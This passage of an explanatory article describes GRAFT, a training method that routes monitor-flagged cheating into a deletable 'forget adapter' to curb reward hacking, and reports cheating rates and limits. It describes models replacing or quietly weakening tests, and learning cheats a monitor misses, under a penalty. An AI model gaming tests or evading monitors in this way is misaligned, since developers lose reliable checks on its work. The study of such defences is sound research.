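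Evading the monitor brings no extra reward, so training does not particularly favor cheating that the monitor misses. Without the double strength in the third step, the generator would learn more slowly from flagged outputs than from unflagged ones, and the monitor would indirectly act as a penalty.

The generator also sometimes trains with only the retain adapter switched on. Otherwise, nothing would ensure that the model works once the forget adapter is removed. This training uses a separate set of programming problems where the model cannot cheat.

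Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code, using a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. Their monitor caught every case where the model replaced the test with one that always passed, but missed all other kinds of cheating.

| Training | Outputs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty from the monitor | about 26% |
| Both adapters, but every output updates both | about 22% |
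| GRAFT, after deleting the forget adapter | 1.6% |

Under the penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to weaken it in a way the monitor missed. A developer relying on the monitor alone would have found no cheating. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of outputs during training, but hardly at all once the researchers deleted the forget adapter. Its accuracy on problems where cheating was impossible ended 16 percentage points above its starting point according to the paper's text, and 19 points above according to its detailed results.

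The kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common with GRAFT. Ward and colleagues suggest that this was because the model could already earn the full reward by replacing the test.

That can't be the whole explanation. In some of their six experiments with a much smaller model, the generator used undetected cheats throughout training, yet deleting the forget adapter still removed most of the cheating. In one of these experiments, the model earned a bonus for certain emphatic words, and the monitor recognised only some of them. A penalty taught the model to use a word that the monitor missed, while GRAFT suppressed all the rewarded words. The forget adapter may have learned a general tendency that covered both the words the monitor recognised and those it missed, but the researchers describe their evidence for this as limited.

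The researchers also adapted GRAFT to training on recorded examples. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on programming examples, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of those were labeled as cheating. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did, while a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of them. Without that instruction, most methods gave low cheating rates and the differences between them were unclear. Each method had only one training run.

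### When GRAFT fails

GRAFT often teaches the intended task less well than a penalty does. If the generator learns to cheat on every problem, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. This happened in one version of a sorting task, where a penalty did slightly better because it gave the generator an incentive to try honest solutions on more of the problems. Honest outputs also update both adapters, so deleting one can remove useful skills.

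The method also depends on the monitor catching examples that resemble the ones it misses. If undetected cheating has little in common with the detected kind, the retain adapter can learn it like any other rewarded behaviour. Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would be a better choice than penalties. Developers can combine GRAFT with penalties by using one monitor for routing and another for penalties.

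None of their reinforcement learning experiments used an LLM judge as the monitor, and the reward in Countdown-Code came from a program. A student that exploits a learned critic through ordinary mistakes would be a harder case. The monitor would first have to detect some of the wrong sums. Wrong and right sums may also come from largely the same parameters, in which case the developer could not delete those behind the wrong sums without damaging the student's ability to produce right ones.
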